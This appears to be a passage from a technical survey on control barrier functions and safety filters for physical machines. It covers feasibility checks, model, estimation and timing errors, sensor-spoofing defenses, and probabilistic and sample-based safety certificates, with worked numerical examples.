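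A permanent guarantee requires a safe action to exist at every state in the protected set. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to check this for linear dynamics and linear safety limits. It groups the constraints that act on the same combination of actuators, so that each constraint in a group sets a lower or an upper bound on the value of that combination. The actuator limits also count as bounds. If the groups are independent of each other and the actuators can set each value freely within a range, a safe action exists exactly when the largest lower bound in every group does not exceed the smallest upper bound. These bounds are linear in the state, so a linear program can decide whether a safe action exists throughout the protected set.

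Their example is a point with a position and a velocity, five safety limits and an acceleration between −2 and 2. The original protected set contains the state with position 2 and velocity −2.8, where one constraint requires an acceleration of at least 2.6. The point can still be kept safe from there. With a constant acceleration of 2, the margin for that limit would fall from 0.2 to 0.04 and then rise again. The filter has no solution at this state because its gain does not let the margin fall fast enough. Mousavi and colleagues repaired the design by halving the first gain for the two position limits, which shrinks the protected set and excludes this state. On the smaller set, the linear program shows that a common final gain works if and only if it is at least 7/19, or about 0.37, and they used 0.4.

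Tuning the final gain cannot fix every design. The gain multiplies the margin, so it has no effect where the margin is zero. If no available action can stop the margin from falling at such a state, the designer has to change the set. Mousavi and colleagues also study avoiding a single ellipsoid without action limits, where the condition is feasible throughout the safe set either for every positive gain or for none.

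The method scales to a simplified linear aircraft model with limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. These limits give six constraints, which act through only two combinations of aileron and rudder. In a more detailed nonlinear simulation, a filter that limited only roll rate and sideslip let the sideways load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. A filter that limited all three kept the load below 0.0078 g. The certificate covers only the linear model, so it does not prove that the filter will always keep the nonlinear model within its limits.

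Nonlinear systems need other tools. *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a function to be a valid barrier for systems whose states must also obey algebraic equations. For a wind turbine, a computer search found polynomials that prove every state in the set has a safe action. The search uses sums of squares, which cannot be negative, so one algebraic identity covers infinitely many states.

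### The price of a smaller set

A certified set smaller than the viability kernel excludes states that the machine could handle, and Dokania and Nakka measured this loss. Their h subtracts the full stopping distance even when the robot is driving past the obstacle or away from it. (*Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* avoids part of this loss by subtracting no braking distance when robot and obstacle are moving apart.) They placed the robot at 10,000 positions in a square of 5 by 5 m around an obstacle with a radius of 1 m, and compared two planners that use the same h:

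| Robot's motion | h ≥ 0 at every planned step | h ≥ 0 only at the end, 2 steps | h ≥ 0 only at the end, 21 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s, not turning | 72% | 74% | 84% |
| 1.5 m/s, turning at 2 radians per second | 44% | 48% | 80% |

The percentages are the share of positions from which a plan exists. The obstacle fills about 12.6 percent of the square, so 84 percent is close to the most that any controller could achieve. A longer plan does not help if every state in it must satisfy h ≥ 0. The planner with the terminal condition could follow a circle only 10 cm from the obstacle at 0.69 m/s, where h is −0.14 m. The planner that required h ≥ 0 throughout stayed too far away or drove too slowly.

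Filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre lose usable states in a similar way. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three of them on a vehicle moving at 2 m/s with at most 0.5 m/s² of acceleration along each axis. Two check whether the backup would be safe if it began at once or almost at once, so they reject many states in which the vehicle could safely follow its policy for a while and switch to the backup later. The third searches over the switching time and accepts many of these states.

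Tight actuator limits make the loss severe in space. In *SafeSpace*, Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) simulated a low-thrust spacecraft around the asteroid Bennu. The spacecraft had to avoid a debris field and stay close enough to the asteroid to collect data. With one small certified set, it was safe but could not approach its desired orbit. Joining several sets recovered some of the lost operating room. The union of controlled invariant sets is itself controlled invariant, because at each state the controller can take the safe action from a set containing that state. Combining the sets in one continuous filter requires an additional compatibility condition. When Ong and colleagues also enlarged each set with a backup controller, the spacecraft followed the desired orbit for a significant part of the mission.

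## Errors in the model, the sensors and the timing

A machine can leave its safe set even when the certificate is valid, because the filter uses a predicted next state, an estimated current state and a fixed time step, none of which matches reality exactly. If the designer can bound these errors, correcting the one-step condition restores the guarantee but shrinks the set of states the machine can use.

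### The effect of a bounded model error

Let f̂ be the filter's model of the dynamics, and suppose that its prediction of the next state is never off by more than ε. Suppose also that h changes by at most L per unit of distance between two states. The true next margin is then at most L·ε below the predicted one. If the filter enforces the usual condition on the prediction, the true margin satisfies

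h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(x(k)) − L·ε.

This is the inequality for a filter that uses slack, with L·ε in place of the slack. Each step can add a new shortfall of up to L·ε, while earlier shortfalls are multiplied by 1 − κ, so the total never exceeds L·ε·(1 + (1 − κ) + (1 − κ)² + …) = L·ε/κ. A system that starts in S can therefore leave it, but its margin never falls below −L·ε/κ, provided the filter can still meet its condition just outside S.

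Take the robot with commanded speed, with h = d as its distance to a line on the floor and κ = 0.2. Suppose that it stands on a slippery slope and slides toward the line at 0.2 m/s on top of its commanded speed, which the filter's model ignores. In a step of 0.1 s the error is L·ε = 0.02 m. The filter permits speeds up to 2·d, so at the line it commands a stop, and the robot slides across:

| Step | Distance past the line | Reversing speed the filter requires |
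|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cm | 0 m/s |
| 1 | 2.0 cm | 0.04 m/s |
| 2 | 3.6 cm | 0.07 m/s |
| 5 | 6.7 cm | 0.13 m/s |
| 10 | 8.9 cm | 0.18 m/s |
| limit | 10 cm | 0.20 m/s |

At 10 cm past the line, the required reversing speed cancels the slide. With κ = 1 the robot would go only 2 cm past the line, because the filter would require the whole correction at once. A small κ makes the approach gentler but allows errors to accumulate.

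To keep the robot behind the line, the designer adds the error to the right-hand side:

h(f̂(x, u)) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(x) + L·ε.

The true next margin is then at least (1 − κ)·h(x), and the original induction works again. With these numbers, the tightened condition is identical to the ordinary condition for the function h − 0.1, so the filter in effect protects a line 10 cm in front of the real one. If the robot slides, it uses up these 10 cm but does not cross the real line.

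Below a margin of 0.1 m, the tightened condition requires an action that raises the predicted margin. The robot can reverse, but with the same numbers the car approaching the wall has no admissible action, because full braking only keeps d − v²/10 constant. A larger fixed buffer would not make the condition feasible, because each further step of braking could lose another 0.02 m. The designer needs a different h, such as one whose stopping distance assumes braking at 4 m/s² instead of the available 5. Full braking at a speed of 10 m/s then raises the margin by 0.24 m per step, well above the 0.02 m error, but the car must keep 12.5 m from the wall at that speed instead of 10 m. Below about 1 m/s the gain drops under 0.02 m, so this design also needs an error bound that shrinks with speed.

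In *From Learning to Safety*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) first tighten the limits on the state and then relax the barrier condition by an amount that depends on the learning error, so that the filter still has a solution. They developed the method for errors in a learned certificate and warn that these errors compound with errors in the model.

### Where error bounds come from

Data cannot supply ε without some assumption about the dynamics. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, prove this for the extreme case where the part of the dynamics that does not depend on the action is completely unknown. No policy that sees only the current state can then rule out violations, because at the boundary of the safe set, whatever action it picks, some possible dynamics would push the system out. Even a very short record of recent states and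 actions changes this, because the policy can infer the unknown part from the latest motion. But their method requires actions that directly affect every state variable, so it does not apply to the car, whose acceleration changes the speed directly but the distance only later.

Gaussian processes are a common way to get error bounds for learned models. For each state and action, a Gaussian process gives a mean prediction and a variance, which is typically small near the training data and larger elsewhere. The filter can use a multiple of the standard deviation as ε. Ray and colleagues note that the resulting guarantees hold with high probability if the dynamics are as regular as the designer assumed. A model that assumes smooth motion could give a wrong prediction with a small variance when there is a sudden impact.

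Zhou and colleagues add that training Gaussian processes on large datasets takes a lot of computation, and that approximations needing less computation usually underestimate the variance. Their own filter measures the error in the barrier condition directly. After each step, it compares the predicted value of h(x(k+1)) − (1 − κ)·h(x(k)) with the actual value and uses a high quantile of these errors as the next safety margin. An adaptive rule is meant to widen the margin after an error that exceeds it and narrow it otherwise. The filter doesn't need L, but it controls only how often errors exceed the margin and doesn't limit their size.

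Kushwaha and Biron set the margin in their Koopman filter from held-out data. They fitted their linear model to 10,000 transitions from random actions and tested it on 2,000 others. In the tightened condition, they replace L·ε with ρ, the 95th percentile of the error in the predicted barrier value. The invariance proof holds if no later error exceeds ρ and the filter never uses slack, but about one in twenty of the held-out errors exceeded ρ. The test data also came from random actions, whereas a trained policy visits different states. They therefore call ρ a biased estimate and recommend checking it against the errors during training.

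An error bound supports a proof only if it holds for every state the machine can reach and every action it can take there. The largest error in a sample is not such a bound, however large the sample, unless a further assumption limits how much the error can vary between data points.

An empirical ρ is still useful as a warning, because designers can calculate it before training the policy. For the cart-pole, ρ was 0.0009, and the filtered policy never violated its limit in the final evaluations and earned as much reward as an unfiltered one. The two-legged walker had a ρ of 0.70 and broke its speed limit on 37 percent of steps despite the filter. The running robot had a ρ of 1.78, broke its limit on 83 percent of steps and lost 70 percent of its reward. Kushwaha and Biron blame foot impacts, which their linear model cannot capture.

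Going by their numbers, the condition seems hard to meet when the margin is far below zero, although they also argue that it becomes trivially true there. At the walker's lowest margin of −7.8, with κ = 0.9, the condition requires a next margin of at least −0.08. The walker probably can't make such a jump in one step, so the filter would fall back on slack.

### Planning inside a learned world model

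A world model is a learned model that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions, often in a compressed internal description of the state. A planner can use it to compare thousands of action sequences without trying them. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that accurate prediction does not by itself make such a system safe. A planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it can favour actions for which the predictions are too optimistic. The average error on logged data can therefore understate the error for the actions the planner selects.

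*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested a barrier condition that holds only inside a world model. A simulated robot had to drive to a series of goals among hazards. Younger used logged trajectories to train the world model and a network that estimates the distance to the nearest hazard. At each step, the planner looked for a ten-step plan with a high predicted return that met the one-step condition throughout, with κ = 0.05 and h equal to the estimated distance minus a safety buffer. The robot carried out the first action, and the planner planned again. An episode ended at the first violation.

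In the main comparison, with buffers from 0.1 to 0.5 m, 21 percent of 240 episodes ended in a violation. Given the same model and computing time, two standard planners, which sample many random action sequences, had violations in 25 percent of episodes. The difference could be due to chance.

Between 93 and 98 percent of the violations followed a plan that already failed the barrier condition in the model. After such a plan, a violation occurred within ten steps about 3 percent of the time, compared with 0.04 percent after a plan that passed. The planners carried out the failing plans anyway because the constraint was soft and Younger had not built a fallback controller. A fallback controller might have prevented some of the violations. But distance is not a valid barrier function for a robot with momentum, so some plans may have failed the check only once a collision was unavoidable.

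A larger buffer reduced violations only while the planner could still find a feasible plan. On the easier task, widening the buffer from zero to 0.5 m reduced the violation rate from 57 to 7 percent, though the robot earned less reward. On the task with more obstacles, the rate fell from 37 to 13 percent with a buffer of 0.1 or 0.2 m, then rose to 43 percent at 0.5 m. At that setting, the planner converged without finding a feasible plan on 26 percent of steps. Each rate comes from only 30 episodes.

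### Between samples and after delays

The discrete-time condition constrains the state only at the sampling instants. Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s and its filter runs every 0.1 s, so it travels 1 m per step. It is heading straight for a round pillar with a radius of 0.4 m, and is 0.5 m in front of the pillar's centre. The model predicts that it will be 0.5 m behind the centre at the next step. The drone's distance to the pillar's surface is 0.1 m at both instants, so the condition holds and the filter allows the action, even though the drone would hit the pillar between them.

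*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by adding a constant to the right-hand side of the condition. The constant is large enough that a margin of that size at the next sample rules out a violation during the step. A simple estimate uses the greatest rate R at which the margin can change. Every moment lies within half a step of a sample, so a margin of R·Δt/2 at both ends of the step is enough. For the drone this is 0.5 m, or 5 cm if the filter runs every 0.01 s.

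The designer can enforce this margin by applying the one-step condition to h − 0.5. Adding the full 0.5 m to the right-hand side is more cautious. With κ = 0.2, it would keep a hovering drone 2.5 m from the pillar.

Shorter steps also make the model more accurate. Tan and colleagues point out that the error bound for each step of fourth-order Runge-Kutta, a common numerical integration method, shrinks with the fifth power of the step length, so halving the step divides the bound by 32. But halving the step also halves the time the filter has to compute. Younger's planner needed 0.4 to 0.7 s for each step.

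The machine keeps moving while the controller computes. A car that coasts at 10 m/s for half a second before it brakes needs 15 m to stop instead of 10 m. If it is still accelerating at 3 m/s² during that half second, it needs 18.6 m. A filter that checks the state at the time of measurement would not account for this difference. It should predict the state in which the new action will take effect, using the actions already sent but not yet carried out, and check the safety condition for that state.

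This prediction can magnify earlier errors. If one step of the dynamics enlarges the difference between two states by at most a factor L_f, an error of δ becomes at most L_f·δ + ε after one step, where ε bounds the model error added in that step. The same bound applies to each later step. If L_f is 1.02, 25 steps multiply the initial error by up to 1.64, not counting the model errors added along the way.

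### Acting on an estimated state

Controllers usually have to estimate the state from sensor readings. Let x̂ be the estimate, and suppose that it is never more than δ from the true state x. The estimated current margin can then be wrong by L·δ, and the predicted next margin by L·L_f·δ on top of the model error. The following condition covers all of these errors:

h(f̂(x̂, u)) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(x̂) + L·(L_f + 1 − κ)·δ + L·ε.

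The true next margin is at least the left-hand side minus (L·L_f·δ + L·ε). The remaining term, L·(1 − κ)·δ, covers the case where the true current margin is larger than the estimated one. So the true state satisfies the original one-step condition.

Tan and colleagues leave out the (1 − κ) part of this correction. Their proof then relies on the estimated margin staying nonnegative, but a new estimate can make it negative if the estimation error is large compared with their allowance for motion between samples.

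The general formula can be very cautious. For the robot with commanded speed, a perfect model and a distance estimate accurate to 5 cm, the correction is 9 cm. With κ = 0.2, the robot would stop at an estimated distance of 45 cm. But its true distance is at least the estimate minus 5 cm, so a speed limit of 2·(d̂ − 0.05), where d̂ is the estimated distance, is safe for every possible true position and lets the robot approach to an estimated distance of 5 cm. The formula is much stricter because it adds the worst-case errors in the two margins, although here both errors come from the same mistaken distance and largely cancel.

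*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced measurement-robust barrier functions, which require a single action that is safe for every state compatible with the estimate. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined these functions with backup manoeuvres in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* and tested the result on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. These designs guarantee that the true state stays safe as long as the error bound is correct and an action that is safe for every compatible state exists.

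Later designs relax or extend this guarantee. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) aims to keep the state in the original set when δ is small, but only in an enlarged set when δ is larger. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also accounts for limits on the action. It keeps the state estimate inside a set chosen so that the true state must also be safe.

A valid ordinary barrier function does not guarantee that a measurement-robust one exists, as Rober, Jia and How (2026) point out in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. If an obstacle is straight ahead and the robot might be slightly to the left or right of its centre, the best direction to steer depends on which side the robot is on. A filter that needs one action for all possible states may make the robot hesitate or stop. Checking only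 the estimated state, with an added margin, avoids this but tends to allow collisions when the estimation error is large.

Rober and colleagues propose a compromise for continuous time. Their filter takes the worst case over all possible states for the part of the condition that does not involve the action, and evaluates the action's effect only at the estimate. This does not cover the difference between the action's effect at the estimate and at the true state. The filter can bound that difference once it has chosen an action. If the condition holds with a margin at least as large as the bound, it also holds at the true state at that moment. A permanent guarantee requires this test to succeed at every moment. A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which is faster but has no guarantee.

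They compared the filters on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, using 1,000 flights for each filter and error level:

| Filter | Unsafe flights, error level 0.1 | Unsafe flights, error level 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Estimate plus small fixed margin | 0% | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Estimate plus large fixed margin | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
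| Estimate plus adaptive margin | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| One action for all possible states | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Compromise, worst-case calculation | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Compromise, neural network | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

With the filter that needs one action for all possible states, 2 to 3 percent of flights failed to reach the goal in time. As in Kim's trials, the zeros do not prove that a filter is safe.

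Rober and colleagues then tested a four-legged robot that used its own motion sensors to navigate between two obstacles. The sensors underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18 percent, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot collided in three of ten trials with an ordinary filter and in none of ten with the neural one. If the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would still occur with the ordinary filter about 11 percent of the time by chance. The recorded paths are more convincing evidence, because they show that the ordinary filter misplaced the obstacles relative to the robot.

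No constant δ covers this kind of drift. After 5 m the robot can be 0.9 m ahead of its estimate, and after 50 m it can be 9 m ahead. Rober and colleagues let the error bound grow during each trial. On a long journey without an outside position fix, the required margin would eventually exceed the free space.

### Falsified measurements

An attacker who can alter the measurements can introduce errors larger than δ. The filter checks the state that the sensors report. If the false readings describe a plausible and safe trajectory, the filter approves actions that suit that trajectory, and the invariance proof applies to it. The real machine is in a different state and receives the same actions with no guarantee of safety, even if the filter's model, certificate and solver are all correct.

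Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle that had to stay within 3 m of a centre line while an attacker falsified the readings from two of its five sensors. The vehicle left the permitted band, although the false readings showed it following its planned path.

Their defence relies on redundant sensors. They assume that the attacker knows the whole system but can alter only a fixed set of at most s of the p sensors. The filter reconstructs a state from the recent readings of each group of p − s sensors and discards it if those readings are inconsistent with the dynamics. At least one group contains only unaltered sensors, so the true state is always among the remaining candidates.

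If any p − 2s sensors are enough to determine the state, only one candidate remains, because every group of p − s sensors includes at least p − 2s uncorrupted ones. The filter can then identify the true state, and the ordinary guarantee applies. With fewer redundant sensors, several candidates may remain, and the filter must find one action that is safe for all of them. Tan and colleagues say it is generally difficult to verify in advance that such an action will exist. In their simulation, any three of the five sensors could determine the state while the vehicle was turning or moving diagonally. That is enough to identify the true state when one sensor gives false readings, but not always when two do. The filter still kept the vehicle inside the band with two false sensors.

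Noise and model errors turn each candidate state into a small region. Tan and colleagues show that if any p − 2s uncorrupted sensors can locate the state to within δ, all candidates lie within 4δ of the true state. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) extends the reconstruction to bounded measurement noise for flight control.

There can be too many groups to check quickly. With 20 sensors, five of which may be false, there are 15,504. Reconstructing the state is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) offers a faster scheme for linear systems, which splits the reconstruction into smaller problems. Redundancy does not help if the attacker controls every sensor, because no group can then be trusted.

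## When each step is only probably safe

The previous section's buffers work only if errors have a largest possible value. Gaussian noise, a common model for gusts and sensor errors, has no such limit. Schoellig and colleagues explain that invariance can be guaranteed for every disturbance when disturbances are bounded, but only in probability or in expectation when they are random. Both of these guarantees weaken as the number of steps grows.

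### How small risks add up

Suppose that a controller runs ten steps a second, and that each step independently has a probability p = 10⁻⁴ of taking the system out of S. An hour has 36,000 steps, so the probability of an hour without failure is

(1 − 0.0001)^36,000 ≈ 0.027.

Only 2.7 percent of hours pass without failure. To raise that share to 99 percent, the designer has to reduce p to about 2.8·10⁻⁷, or one failure in 3.6 million steps.

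This calculation gives a lower bound even if the failures are not independent. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) assumes that from every state in S, the controller keeps the next state in S with probability at least 1 − p. The noise has the same distribution at every step, whatever happened before. The probability of staying in S for H steps is the product of H conditional probabilities, each the probability of staying one more step given that the state has stayed in S so far. Each factor is at least 1 − p, so the product is at least (1 − p)^H.

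Sometimes a designer knows only the average failure rate p at each step, not a limit that holds from every state. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure in H steps is still at most H·p, however the steps depend on each other. For small risks this gives almost the same requirement, since 0.01/36,000 is also about 2.8·10⁻⁷. But for p = 10⁻⁴ the bound is 3.6, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If ice makes every step fail in one hour out of 10,000 and no step fails otherwise, 99.99 percent of hours are safe, whereas if the same number of failures is spread evenly, every hour contains three or four.

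Reaching such a small p also depends on what the designer knows about the noise. Mestres and colleagues give a sufficient condition that uses only the mean and variance of h(x(k+1)) − (1 − κ)·h(x(k)), the amount by which the next margin exceeds the required one. The mean must lie at least √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above zero. If the designer knows that this quantity is Gaussian, far less is enough:

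| Allowed failure probability per step | Standard deviations needed, Gaussian | Standard deviations needed, any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.3 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 | 100 |
| 2.8·10⁻⁷ | 5.0 | 1,900 |

For a robot whose position varies with a standard deviation of 1 cm per step, the last row gives a buffer of 5 cm with the Gaussian assumption or 19 m without it. The smaller buffer is reliable only if the Gaussian curve still holds five standard deviations from the mean, and few data sets are large enough to check this.

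*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) constrains the long-term probability of staying safe instead of setting per-step limits. The method calculates in advance, for each state, how likely the system is to remain safe over a chosen period. While the system runs, the controller looks only an instant ahead to pick actions that keep this probability above a required level. Most of the computation happens in advance, and it is heavy because rare failures take many simulated runs to estimate.

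### Why certainty for all time is usually impossible

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a minimal example. The next state is the action plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the state must stay between −1 and 1. Even with the best action, which is always zero, the state has a 32 percent chance of leaving this interval at each step, so it stays inside for ten steps only 2.2 percent of the time.

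If Gaussian noise is added to the state at every step, the state eventually leaves any bounded set with probability one. Wherever the controller aims, each step has at least some fixed probability q > 0 of taking the state outside the set. The probability of staying inside for H steps is therefore at most (1 − q)^H, which tends to zero as H grows. A better controller can reduce q enough to delay the exit for centuries, but it cannot reduce q to zero.

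Some systems can stay safe forever even when each step is only probably safe. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that the safe set may contain a region that the system never leaves once it enters. The probability of permanent safety is then the probability of reaching that region without failing first. For example, once a car with unreliable brakes has parked in front of the wall, variations in brake force no longer matter. A robot that can back away from a wall indefinitely also has a positive chance of never touching it, because its safe set is unbounded.

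In continuous time, noise builds up gradually and a controller can react before the state reaches the boundary, so certainty is sometimes possible, but the conditions are easy to get wrong. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) uses a toy example to refute a 2021 theorem that guaranteed safety with probability one. The paper proves that the guarantee does hold for reciprocal barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the boundary, and derives a corrected condition for ordinary ones. The condition depends on how fast the ratio of controlled motion to noise grows near the boundary. Unlimited actions are therefore important to the result, but real motors can't produce them.

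### Barrier conditions that hold on average

Many stochastic barrier functions require the one-step condition only in expectation:

E[h(x(k+1)) | x(k)] ≥ (1 − κ)·h(x(k)).

An action can meet this condition and still carry a considerable risk of failure. With κ = 0.2 and a margin of 10, the expected next margin must be at least 8. An action that leaves the margin at 10 with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1, dropping the margin to −10, meets this requirement exactly.

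The condition still limits the risk over a finite number of steps, provided that h never exceeds some constant B. To see why, fix a horizon of H steps and define

W(k) = B − (1 − κ)^(H−k)·h(x(k)).

1. W is never negative, because h is at most B.
2. W does not rise on average from one step to the next. The expected margin may shrink by the factor 1 − κ, but the factor in front of it grows by 1/(1 − κ). A process with this property is called a *supermartingale*.
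3. If h becomes negative at any step up to H, W exceeds B at that step.

Ville's inequality states that a nonnegative supermartingale ever exceeds a level B with probability at most W(0)/B. The reason is simple. Stop the process when it first exceeds B. If this happened with probability greater than W(0)/B, the average of the stopped process would be greater than W(0), although W never rises on average. Therefore

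probability of leaving S within H steps ≤ 1 − (1 − κ)^H·h(x(0))/B.

Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, prove a general version of this bound, based on earlier work by Harold Kushner. They assume that h is continuous and has an upper bound, that the starting state is known, that the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, and that the expected condition holds at every state. The condition isn't needed outside S if the process is stopped when it first leaves S. Requiring an upper bound on h excludes natural margins such as the distance to a wall, which is unbounded.

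A filter that enforces the condition also has to account for the curvature of the margin. The car's margin, d − v²/10, falls faster at higher speeds, so random variation in speed lowers the average margin. If the next speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the expected margin is 0.025 m lower than the margin at the expected speed. A filter that predicts only the average next state would overlook this reduction at every step.

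The bound weakens quickly with the horizon. With κ = 0.2, a system that starts at the largest possible margin has a risk bound of 20 percent after one step and 89 percent after ten. κ would have to be about 2.8·10⁻⁷, the same as for p, to give a bound of 1 percent over the hour of 36,000 steps. In a deterministic system κ only sets how gently the machine approaches the boundary, but here it also sets how much risk each step is allowed.

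If the expected margin never falls at all, the factor (1 − κ)^H disappears and the bound is 1 − h(x(0))/B for every horizon. If it falls by at most c per step, the bound rises by c/B per step. Laurenti and Lahijanian write this version with a function that is nonnegative everywhere and at least 1 outside the safe set. If the function starts at no more than η and its expected value rises by at most β per step, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least

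1 − (η + β·H).

The safety guarantee depends heavily on the choice of function. Suppose a state starts between −0.25 and 0.25, moves at random with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The true probability that it does so is about 0.99. A polynomial found by computer search guarantees a probability of at least 0.8275. A function that is 0 inside the set and 1 outside gives no guarantee, because a state at the edge leaves with probability 0.5, so β is 0.5 and the bound reaches zero after two steps. Both bounds are below the true probability because β has to cover the worst state in the set at every step, even if the system rarely goes there.

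More computation can close the gap. The exact safety probability satisfies a backward recursion, in which the value of each state is the average value of the states that may follow it. Dividing the state space into small cells approximates this recursion. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the result converges to the true optimum as the cells shrink, and show that barrier functions of this kind have no such guarantee.

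Knowing more about the noise also helps. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner and colleagues replace Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which needs no upper bound on h. It requires instead that the margin never land more than b below its expected value and that its variance at each step be at most σ². If the expected margin does not fall, the risk over H steps is at most

(v/(r + v))^(r+v)·e^r, with r = h(x(0))/b and v = σ²·H/b².

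With a starting margin of 5 m, b = 1 m and σ = 0.1 m, Freedman's bound limits the risk over 100 steps to 0.3 percent, while Ville's inequality with B = 10 m gives 50 percent. Over an hour of 36,000 steps, Freedman's bound rises to 97 percent and Ville's stays at 50, so neither is better at every horizon. Freedman's bound also excludes Gaussian noise, which can exceed any limit b.

### A one-step certificate from samples

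All these bounds need some knowledge of the dynamics or the noise. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, assume neither. Their method uses only observed transitions, each consisting of a state and the state one step later with the controller running. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the guarantee has three layers:

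With confidence at least 1 − δ, at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in S have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of still being in S at the next step.

The confidence 1 − δ allows for an unlucky sample. The fraction α₁ is the share of S, by volume, that the certificate does not cover. The probability α₂ allows for noise at the states it does cover.

In the simplest version, the designer draws N states uniformly from S and observes one transition from each. A linear program then searches for a function h that satisfies the one-step condition on all N transitions. If it finds one, the guarantee holds, provided that

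N ≥ 2/(α₁·α₂)·(ln(1/δ) + m + 1),

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in h. The product α₁·α₂ comes from Markov's inequality. If more than a fraction α₁ of the states had an exit probability above α₂, a random transition would leave S with probability above α₁·α₂, and a sample of this size would almost certainly have revealed it.

The function h matters less here than in earlier sections, because Wu and colleagues set it to a negative constant outside S and the search can return h = 0 everywhere inside. The program therefore succeeds exactly when no sampled transition leaves S. Counting exits would give the same answer with fewer samples and no barrier function. For α₁ = α₂ = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, about 5,520 transitions without an exit are enough, whereas the formula requires 15,053 for a system with two state variables. With seven variables it requires 114,253, because m doubles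 with each variable.

The second version observes several transitions from each state. The third replaces the fixed α₂ with a bound that varies from state to state, using a barrier condition in expectation. Wu and colleagues tested all three on nine simulated systems with two to seven state variables, aiming to cover about 95 percent of states with a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁶:

| Version | Sampled states, first system | Transitions per state | Result on the nine systems |
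|---|---|---|---|
| One transition per state | 15,053 | 1 | 5 certified |
| Several transitions per state | 3,764 | 45 | 5 certified |
| Bound that varies with the state | 3,764 | 1,357 | average one-step bound from 99% down to 49% |

Every run finished within 40 seconds, even though the last version used about 5 million transitions on the first system. Uniform sampling can miss transitions that leave the set. Some disturbances carry the first system out of it, but none of a billion simulated transitions from uniformly drawn states did.

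Wu and colleagues also ran two tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the first, a conventional controller had to hold a car's speed between 20 and 60 km/h, and all three versions certified it. In the second, a policy trained by reinforcement learning had to follow another car at a distance of 5 to 15 m, with a speed difference of at most 20 km/h. The first version failed even with α₁ = α₂ = 0.5, and the second failed even with α₁ = 0.25 and α₂ = 0.5. The third gave a one-step safety bound that averaged 84 percent and did not exceed 94 percent at any state. If the bound were 94 percent at every state, it would fall to 54 percent after ten steps.

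### Applying the certificate again and again

Wu and colleagues argue that engineers can get long-term assurance by applying the guarantee repeatedly while the system runs. In their view, the chance of a safe next step depends on where the state lies and not on how often the system goes there. They use the uniform distribution only as a fixed measure of the covered region's size, so it stays valid as the system moves. They conclude that, at each step, the current state is covered with high probability, as measured by the uniform distribution. They concede that this does not guarantee safety for every trajectory, and they consider such a guarantee infeasible for a black-box system.

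The first part of the argument is correct, since a covered state is covered however the system reached it. But the probability that the current state is covered depends on where the policy takes the system, so it need not equal the share of S that is covered.

Suppose a car always coasts toward the wall at 10 m/s, and let S contain all positions up to 25 m away. The car moves 1 m per step, so from 96 percent of these positions, the next position is certain to be in S too. The three-layer statement is therefore true for α₁ = 0.05 and any α₂, yet every trajectory hits the wall within 26 steps.

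The sampling test would reject this car, because about 4 percent of the sampled transitions would leave S, but it can accept a policy that fails in a smaller region. For example, a policy might drive a robot from anywhere in a 10 m by 10 m room to a target beside a staircase, and then over the edge from a patch of 10 square centimetres. The patch covers 0.001 percent of the room, so a uniform sample of 15,053 positions misses it 86 percent of the time. When it does, the resulting certificate is true, but every run ends with the robot falling down the stairs. Learned policies are prone to this concentration because they steer toward the states with the highest reward.

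The guarantee would carry over to the states the system visits if the designer could bound how concentrated those visits are. If the probability that the system is in any given region is at most c times that region's share of the volume, then the probability that it is in an uncovered state is at most c·α₁. For α₁ = 0.05, this bound is uninformative once c reaches 20, because it is then at least 1. For a black-box system, the designer cannot calculate c without further data.

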